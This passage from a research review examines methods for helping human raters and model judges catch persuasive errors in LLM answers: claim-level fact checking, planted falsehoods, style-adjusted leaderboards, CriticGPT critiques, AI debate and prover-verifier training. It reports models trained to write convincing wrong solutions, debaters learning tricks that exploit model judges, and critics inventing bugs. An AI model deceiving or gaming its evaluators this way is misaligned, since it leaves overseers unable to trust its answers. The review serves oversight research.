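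Even when raters score qualities separately, their judgment of one can affect their score for another. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors. Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) took unusual care to prevent this in *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*. They tested systems that turn an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a diagram of what a sentence means, into English. Nine people trained to read these diagrams scored the sentences for fluency before seeing the diagrams. They then used the diagrams to score the same sentences for adequacy, meaning how accurately each one expressed its diagram. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68 in a pilot and 0.58 in the main study.

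These correlations don't prove that fluency influenced the adequacy scores, since a system that gets the grammar wrong will often get the meaning wrong too. Manning and colleagues conclude that people could largely judge the two qualities separately. One comparison supports them, in which a system scored five points out of 100 higher than another on fluency but four points lower on adequacy.

The least fluent system's results are harder to interpret. It got the lowest adequacy score of the five, at 54, even though it had the fewest sentences marked as leaving out information (17.5%) or adding it (9%). The most fluent system scored 81 for adequacy, with 34.5% of its sentences marked for missing information. Bad grammar may have unfairly lowered the least fluent system's adequacy score. But people also marked 57.5% of its sentences as incomprehensible, which makes it hard to tell what information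 those sentences left out.

A designer who wants separate scores can copy the order of this survey, asking about style first and showing the source only afterwards. Giving each question to different raters should reduce leakage further, since no rater's answer to one question can influence their answer to another. But the designer then has to pay for a separate reading for each question, and no study has shown that splitting the questions this way makes raters better at catching persuasive errors.

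### Checking one claim at a time

Raters can also judge each claim in an answer separately. A claim taken out of its paragraph loses most of the tone, formatting and narrative that made it persuasive, and the rater has to check it against a source instead of relying on an impression of the whole answer.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed this method using biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, each wrote a set. Raters split every biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, starting from a draft list by InstructGPT. Other raters looked up each relevant fact in the English Wikipedia and labelled it as supported or not supported. The score for one biography is

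FActScore = supported facts / all facts

and a model's score is the average over the biographies it didn't decline to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on a sentence would often have been misleading. Facts later in a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, so a rater who read the opening carefully and skimmed the rest would have overestimated the biography's accuracy.

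When two raters labelled the same facts, they agreed 88–96% of the time, depending on the system. But the work was slow. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and each cost about $4 to rate, which is roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work at the hourly pay of $15 to $25.

Min and colleagues make three assumptions that hold better for biographies than for most answers: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three. The second is the most troubling, because a medical answer with 29 correct facts and one fatal dose would score 97%. An answer can also score well by saying very little, because the method counts a model's errors but not the important facts it left out.

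Even fact-by-fact labels contain mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that raters had labelled unsupported and found that three labels were wrong, typically because the fact appeared on a different Wikipedia page. Another five facts were subjective statements, such as praise copied from a journalist.

Splitting an answer into facts also can't catch paltering, because the facts may all be true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a second scheme that handles this better, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in which raters judge the whole output against its source. Raters answer two yes-or-no questions. First, they say whether they can understand everything in the output. They do this without seeing the source, because they might use it to make sense of a vague sentence.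 Then they see the source and say whether it fully supports the output. As a test, they put "according to the article" in front of the output and ask whether the result is accurate. They must answer no if the wording is misleading or leaves out important context, even if the details match the source.

Rashkin and colleagues used nine full-time raters and had five of them judge each output. The raters first judged a pilot set of 50 to 100 outputs and justified every verdict in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. In one test, the raters judged answers from models that were given the source document and from similar models that weren't. They found that the source supported 87–88% of the understandable answers from models that were given it, but only 22–25% of those from models that weren't. In the two tasks with an expert check,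 the raters' verdicts on support matched the experts' 78–86% of the time.

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. In one set of conversations, human-written replies passed the test for support only 16% of the time. A person can easily say something true that isn't in the one sentence given as the source. For ordinary chatbot answers, somebody would first have to find a reliable source for each answer, and for many questions there isn't one.

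There is good evidence that trained raters can apply both schemes consistently, but neither team tested whether the schemes protect raters from persuasive wording. They probably do, because splitting an answer into claims removes much of the style before the rater judges them. But a claim can still be appealing in itself, for example because it agrees with a stereotype, and a rater who is sure a claim is true may not look it up.

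Claim-level checking also can't replace ratings of coherence or tone, which are properties of the whole text. Because it takes much more work than a quick score, a designer might check only a random sample of answers and use the results to judge how far the quick scores can be trusted.

### Giving raters the means and motive to check

The next choices concern the raters and how they work. The table shows the closest evidence for each condition.

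| Condition | Closest evidence | Whether the errors were persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sources | Crowdworkers who could search still missed most factual errors; nobody worked without access for comparison | Some were in assertive answers |
| More time | Unhurried readers judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for hurried ones | Not varied |
| Expertise | Experts penalised planted major errors much more than crowdworkers did | No, but some were in longer answers |
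| Pay for accuracy | People judged political headlines better | Some headlines suited the reader's politics |
| Accuracy prompts | Small, inconsistent improvements in which news people chose to share | Prompts may work less well on persuasive falsehoods |
| Warnings with a refutation | Readers told manipulative text from sound text better | Yes, but the readers weren't rating models |

Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that allowing raters to search helps little unless they have time to do it. A designer can save raters time by giving them the relevant passage, as Rashkin and colleagues did. Even that may not be enough if raters have as little time to consult it as those in Wen and colleagues' study. The evidence on extra time comes from headlines and shows only a small benefit, but time may matter more for long answers because they contain more to check.

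Using expert raters has the best support from actual rating work, since Wu and Aji had experts and crowdworkers judge the same planted errors. But experts are expensive. In that study, crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons and experts judged only 200. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the experts may have spent longer on each pair. Elangovan and colleagues recommend testing raters on outputs with known answers, both in a qualification exam and during the work. This identifies raters who do badly, whether they lack knowledge or have stopped paying attention.

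In a review of misinformation research, van der Linden and colleagues report that paying people for accuracy reduced political bias and made them better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, mainly because they accepted more true headlines that didn't suit their politics. If raters respond the same way, payment will make them more willing to accept unwelcome truths but do less to stop them accepting appealing falsehoods. Wen and colleagues' raters earned more for correct verdicts and were still often misled. Paying for accuracy also requires gold labels for at least some outputs, so that the designer knows whom to reward.

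An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true. It is easy to add, but van der Linden and colleagues describe its effects as small and its replications as mixed. Most of these experiments measured which headlines people would share, and in one the benefit seemed to wear off after several headlines. Prompts probably help people who could recognize a falsehood but aren't thinking about accuracy. Raters whose form already asks about accuracy need the reminder less, and it won't help those who still believe a falsehood after thinking about it.

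A warning can do more if it explains what to look for. In psychological inoculation, readers learn that someone may try to mislead them, see a weakened example of the trick, and learn why it is wrong. For raters, the example could be a confident answer with an invented quotation, shown alongside the real passage. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false. However, the re-analysis of the Bad News game found mostly a general rise in suspicion.

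Some of that suspicion may come from experiments that show people more false items than true ones. Feedback on their performance can also reduce people's indiscriminate suspicion. A training session for raters should therefore include correct answers in a confident style, and tell raters when they have wrongly rejected one. The effects of inoculation fade, though brief reminders have extended them to three months or more. Van der Linden and colleagues were writing about the public, and it is unknown whether any of this applies to paid raters who judge hundreds of model outputs.

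### Rewriting answers in one style

A designer can try to remove differences in style rather than teach raters to ignore them. A program can remove emoji and the formatting for bold text and headings without changing a word. Tone and vividness are harder to remove because they are part of the wording, so the designer would need a person or a language model to rewrite every answer in the same neutral prose.

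The rewrite can change what the answer claims. If a model writes that a drug "may help some patients" and the rewrite says that it helps patients, a defensible statement becomes a false one, and the model loses marks for an error it didn't make. A rewrite can also help a bad answer by correcting a wrong date or removing a contradiction. Attempts to change only the style can easily change the content too, as happened when Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer cautiously.

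One safeguard is to list the atomic facts in the original and in the rewrite, then have someone who doesn't know which is which compare the lists. The lists need to include how certain each claim is, or a change from "may help" to "helps" will go unnoticed. This check could take as much work as checking the facts directly. That may be worthwhile for a small test set that a developer will use many times, but probably isn't for thousands of daily ratings.

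Removing hedges and emphasis also discards useful information. A model that sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong is more useful than one that always sounds sure, but raters can't reward it for this if every answer has the same tone. Raters could judge accuracy from the rewritten version, and tone and clarity from the original.

Rewriting is a reasonable measure, but no study has directly tested it against persuasive errors. It may also be harder than it sounds, because two texts can match on every feature the designer thought of and still read differently. GPT-4o's persuasive messages kept their advantage with readers even after researchers matched them to people's messages.

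### Planting known falsehoods

With any design, evaluators can plant errors among the ordinary outputs to find out how easily their raters are swayed. The usual test question only shows whether a rater can spot an error. To measure the effect of persuasive style, evaluators should write two versions of each planted error that make the same claims, one plain and one persuasive. Each rater should see only one version, and the outputs should also include true answers in both styles.

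For example, an answer might give the boiling point of a liquid as 10 degrees too high. The plain version states the figure in one sentence. The persuasive version states the same figure confidently, in fluent prose, and adds a vivid but accurate comparison. A difference in false positive rates between the two versions would be due to the presentation. The comparison adds a little content, so researchers should check that it doesn't make the error easier or harder to detect.

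The main difficulty is collecting enough verdicts. Suppose that raters accept 30% of plain falsehoods and the designer wants to be able to detect a rise to 45% for persuasive ones. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The approximate number of independent judgements needed for each version is

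n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The figure of 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.45, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 judgements for each version and 320 in total.

These judgements would have to be independent, and they won't be if each rater judges many items. A lenient rater will accept most falsehoods in either style, so 20 verdicts from one person give less information than one verdict each from 20 people. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same rater. If each rater judges 20 falsehoods in one style and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9 and each version needs about 460 judgements.

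The designer can reduce this penalty by giving every rater a mixture of plain and persuasive falsehoods, so that each rater's leniency affects the rates for both kinds. The test also needs many different falsehoods. If 160 people judge the same one, the result will be precise but will apply only to that one.

Detecting a rise in false positives takes far less data than finding out whether a persuasive style makes raters less discerning or just readier to accept everything. Suppose the style raises acceptance of falsehoods from 30% to 45% and of true answers from 70% to 80%. Showing that the 15-point rise is really larger than the 10-point rise would take about 2,600 independent judgements of each of the four kinds of answer (true and false, with and without the persuasive style). Most evaluations could collect enough judgements to detect a rise in false positives, but not enough to explain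 it this precisely.

Planted errors should also be rare enough that raters don't become more suspicious, as people do when they see an unusual number of falsehoods. If one output in 20 is a planted falsehood, collecting 320 judgements of planted falsehoods requires 6,400 ratings. A large contractor might collect that many in a week, but a small academic study might have to accept a higher share of planted errors and a less realistic result.

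Afterwards, the designer should remove the planted answers from any data used for training and tell raters which ones were false. Van der Linden and colleagues advise against repeating misinformation without a correction, and raters who aren't told may go on believing a persuasive falsehood they read.

This audit only measures the problem, but unlike most of the other methods, it shows a designer whether the others are working. If false positives are just as common after a change to the pay or the instructions, the change hasn't helped. Wu and Aji came closest to running such an audit, but they varied length and grammar, not persuasiveness.

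### Adjusting the votes afterwards

When the ratings are already in, a designer can still adjust for style statistically. Arena's style control, which has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025 according to *RSI Arena*, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + g × s)

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + e^−x), a and b are the scores of the two models, s is the difference in style between their answers, and g is how much that difference affects votes. The calculation finds the values of a, b and g that best fit all the votes. It then ranks the models by their scores, which predict how often each model would win if the two answers had the same style.

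Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. The logarithm of the odds, 0.6 to 0.4, is 0.405. If A's answers are usually longer and the fitted value of g × s is 0.40, that leaves only 0.005 as the difference between the models. The adjusted win rate is logistic(0.005), or about 50%, so the two models look equally good. If B's answers had been longer by the same amount, A would win only about 40% of votes under the formula.

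Li and colleagues measure differences in length relative to the total, as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, with a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. They treat headings, lists and bold text similarly. The method can separate the effect of style from that of the model because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the calculation attributes much of its success to length.

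But a model may write more when it has more to say. Li and colleagues mention reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If half of the 0.40 in the example reflects better content, the correct adjusted win rate would be about 55%, and style control would have removed an advantage that A deserved. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a model's adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill", and in their data the adjustments didn't bring the ranking closer to measured capability.

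The risk grows as designers adjust for more features. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between medical answers, adjusts for length, formatting and whether an answer contains citations. The adjustment records only whether citations are present, so it treats a decorative citation the same as one that lets a doctor check a dose.

Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adjusts for tone and emoji, has a similar problem. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. In those cases, adjusting for tone penalises the model that followed the request.

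Style control also cannot detect falsehoods. It makes the same adjustment for two answers with the same length and formatting, even if one is invented. The standard features don't include assertiveness, the part of style most clearly linked to missed errors. The adjustment would even raise the score of a model that wrote short, confident falsehoods without formatting, because it offsets the disadvantage of being brief. A designer could add a measure of assertiveness, but confident answers may also be right more often, and the adjustment would then remove some of the credit for being right.

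Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and hope to run randomised trials, which could show how much credit the adjustment wrongly removes. Suppose that A has an advantage of 0.40 in log-odds and style control attributes all of it to formatting, but removing the formatting at random lowers A's log-odds of winning by only 0.15. The other 0.25 came from something that tends to accompany formatting, perhaps better content, and A's adjusted win rate should be about 56% instead of 50%.

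## Giving raters critiques, debates or model judges

All of these designs leave raters to find the errors themselves. Another approach is to have someone else, usually a model, point out possible errors, so that the rater only has to decide whether they are real, which is often easier than finding them. The Arena voter who accepted that two very different cake pans were the same size probably didn't work out the areas. A note giving them as about 64 and 117 square inches could have let the voter catch the error in seconds.

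A critic, a model that looks for faults in answers, might object wrongly, and the rater might then reject a good answer. Suppose the critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, and raters accept every answer unless they believe an objection to it.

| Invented figures | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
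| No critic | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Rater believes every objection | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Rater checks each objection | 90% | 28% | 1.86 | −0.35 |

A rater who believes every objection accepts fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths, and is hardly better at telling them apart than a rater with no critic. The rater in the last row dismisses three quarters of the mistaken objections but only a tenth of the sound ones, so she tells truths from falsehoods much better. A critic is therefore most useful when people can judge objections more easily than answers and make the effort to judge them.

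### Critiques of computer programs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one, so that the errors would be known but hard to find. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

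Training a critic on human ratings could teach it to write persuasive but false criticism, for the same reasons that RLHF could teach a model to write persuasive wrong answers. Planting bugs reduces this risk because the contractors know of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention. The contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

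McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own errors. The 63% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary rating, although a contractor had already caught each of those errors, so they were easier to find than most.

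CriticGPT also complained more about trivial faults and bugs that didn't exist. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real one, but also the more likely it was to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

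where a larger k favours longer critiques. They don't know which balance would produce the best ratings, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of training data for each.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. Other contractors preferred the joint critiques to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

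Another test came closer to measuring the effect on ratings. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not programs. When it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated as flawless.

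This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people see errors, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, so they presumably contained more errors. The researchers don't report gold labels for these answers, so the critiques may have led some contractors to see problems that weren't there. But the contractors didn't simply defer to the critic, since in about three quarters of cases they didn't consider the problem serious.

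McAleese and colleagues assumed that better critiques would lead to better ratings and therefore better models, but they didn't test this by training a model on the assisted ratings. They point out that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. The planted bugs were hard to spot because they were subtle, not because of persuasive wording, so we don't know whether a critique would protect raters from a confident tone.

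### Debate and the single adviser

A critique gives the rater only one side of the argument. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed for AI oversight in 2018, another model can answer the critique. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used a typical procedure. A rater reads a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They say whether they think it is true and how confident they are, from 0 to 100. One copy of GPT-4o argues that the claim is true and another that it is false, both citing sources the researchers supplied. The rater can then question either debater or point out a weakness. After three such rounds, the rater gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and their reasons.

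Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one side and answers the rater's questions. They assign the adviser the wrong side half the time. Consultancy is meant to resemble ordinary RLHF, where raters see a model's case for its answer but no case against it.

Early experiments with debate, mostly using multiple-choice questions about stories the raters hadn't read, gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make people more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the rater couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more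 persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

The last result is encouraging, but some of the benefit may have come from debaters passing on information from the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without hidden information, it was not consistently better than having a model judge answer the question directly.

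### Trials with people who already had an opinion

Two recent trials measured what people believed before the debate. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues asked about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before giving up.

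| Subject and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science, debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science, single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science, debate followed by a different question on the same subject (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In the COVID-19 trial, average accuracy changed little with a single adviser because two large, opposite changes mostly cancelled out. If we combine the groups that Rahman and colleagues report, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. This is much like the one-sided persuasion in the belief experiments.

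The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because most chatbots are right more than half the time. These figures suggest that if people responded in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct verdicts than debate did. But when the adviser was wrong, raters would still judge only 37% of the claims correctly, and those are the errors that are most important to catch in an evaluation.

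Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for people with either set of views. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The two groups differed mainly because a wrong adviser misled sceptics less. When the adviser argued against an answer they had got right, sceptics kept their answer 61% of the time, compared with 40% for people with mainstream views.

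People's confidence was also more realistic after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence (as a proportion) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, so people with an adviser did worse on average than if they had always said 50%.

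These results come from only 68 people, and some of the statistical tests appear to treat each session as if it came from a different person, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. A session took about 11 minutes, much longer than raters usually have.

### How much the 2026 trial shows

Carro and colleagues showed each participant only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 participants chose the right statement, and afterwards 53 did. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the study's many tests (p = 0.028).

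Participants may have started below 50% because the researchers wrote the false statements to be plausible, and about half the participants were mistaken about the general subject. People who guess twice will tend to move from 41% towards 50% without learning anything. But guessing doesn't explain why 35% of those who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right.

However, 92 people are too few to measure accuracy after a debate precisely. The final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so they may have done no better than chance. The advantage over the single adviser is also uncertain. By a rough calculation, the final accuracies differ by 9 points, give or take 15. The improvements differ by 19 points, give or take 17, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct.

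The evidence that the benefit carries over to other questions is weaker still. After reading a debate on one question, 58.4% of people correctly answered a different question on the same general subject, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%. The reported p-value is 1.0, but that reflects a strict correction for many tests. Without the correction, it would be about 0.14. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit appears to transfer because this group was about as accurate as the group asked about the same question. But the difference between the groups could be as large as 15 percentage points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the trial can't show whether the benefit transfers.

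The gold labels are another weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements from published sources without having experts check them.

In the trial, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a single adviser, even though accuracy didn't improve. It rose less after a debate, from 58 to 68.

Combining several people's verdicts also looks promising. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debates. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

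### Whether the debaters need to reply to each other

A full debate takes more work than a single critique, and most of the benefit may come from the first objection. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models. In each pair, the weaker model judged the stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In the single-adviser condition, the model likewise defended its own answer, so neither procedure forced a model to argue for something it had judged false.

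With three of the pairs, debate lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with the single adviser, and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Debate therefore made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. Removing the exchanges after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Debate made no clear difference with the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer much less often when it had a critic's opinion to read, relying on the opinion instead. A critique might make human raters less careful too, but no people took part in this experiment, and five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

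### Objections to debate

The better arguer may win a debate whichever side it is on. Both trials with people had copies of the same model argue the two sides, which should remove most of the difference in skill. But a falsehood still has an advantage when it is easier to defend than the truth, for instance because it is simpler.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in front of a model judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, so skill mattered. But all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured before the debate, which gives some support to the hope that lying is harder than arguing honestly.

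When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's earlier position as clearer and more relevant, even though they were not the ones that won. Similarly, an argument's persuasiveness rating can differ from how much it changes beliefs.

Training could increase the gap in skill or teach debaters to exploit the judge. The evidence so far is mixed. Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper cites an experiment in which debate training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate but also taught the debaters tricks that worked on the model judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less such exploitation than ordinary training on a model's ratings.

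The second speaker may also have an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, some debates let the second model read the first one's latest argument before replying. In those debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Debaters can avoid this by writing at the same time, and researchers can show the rater the arguments in both orders, as the 2026 trial did across its debates. The judge was a single model and the questions had no right answers, so we don't know whether people share this bias or how much it would reduce their accuracy.

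A harder problem is that a false argument may be too complex to refute. If one step in a 200-step argument is wrong, an honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake, and a rater who checks ten steps at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical solution called prover–estimator debate. One model breaks its argument into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, without having to identify the faulty one. Neither trial with people tested this method. Both used fairly simple factual claims, and the 2026 trial limited debaters to 100 words per turn, which leaves little room for either an intricate deception or a careful explanation.

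### Answers written to be checked

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a contest between models, which Elasky and colleagues discuss as a relative of debate. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model, the prover, learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In a second role, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, which helped train the next verifier to be harder to fool.

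Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, these raters became more accurate at checking solutions meant to be correct, but less accurate with those meant to deceive. Clear working seems to help hurried raters, whereas the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder to follow after training. But the contest also produced a version of the model that was good at writing persuasive falsehoods. A developer would release only the helpful version, and would need to be sure that it hadn't also learned to deceive.

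Elasky and colleagues point out that this method makes reasoning easier to follow but doesn't directly make conclusions true. When the prover is in its helpful role, training can withhold reward for a clear but wrong solution only because a program can check the final answer.

### Models as judges

Developers can replace raters with models, which are cheaper and can read every answer to the end. On the COVID-19 claims, model judges were right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues gave the models profiles of particular people to imitate, their accuracy rose to 78.5%. But models may have read about many of these claims during training, so they could do worse on new ones.

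Debate does not reliably help model judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Google's small Gemma model. The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

Model judges also have biases about style. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 biases of model judges and a way to measure them. A model alters an answer without changing whether it is correct, and the researchers check whether the judge's verdict changes. To test for deference to authority, they attach a fake citation. One illustration supports the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 with a page reference to an invented book on algorithms. The researchers found that even advanced models had significant biases on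 some tasks.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers that should have tied. The table shows how much more often each model chose the formatted or longer answer than the alternative. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the model always chose that answer.

| Model judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
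| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The longer answers contained padding but no new facts. When a longer answer was more complete, all five models usually chose it, so they weren't judging by length alone.

To find out whether formatting made the answers easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatted and plain pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models between 73% and 97%. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%, so the gap between humans and models is convincing for the models near 97% but not for one at 73%. The human result does fit the French votes on Compar:IA, where bold text gave answers only a small advantage.

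Asking the models to reason step by step before choosing reduced their preference for formatting but didn't remove it. Claude's score, for example, fell from 0.68 to 0.49. It also helped some models on LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one. Claude's accuracy on 200 of these pairs rose from 74% to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 83.5%.

Another common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. On LLMBar this lowered accuracy for all five models, because some right verdicts became ties. It looked better on ordinary conversations, where Soumik measured success by agreement with human preferences. But a model judge can agree with people by making the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge is harder to sway with a persuasive falsehood.

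A panel of models may not help much if its members share the same weaknesses. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false beliefs about a subject, then had them discuss a debate. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three. The copies tended to go along with the majority, and those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models, but those models also had different personas, so the mixing may not have caused the improvement.
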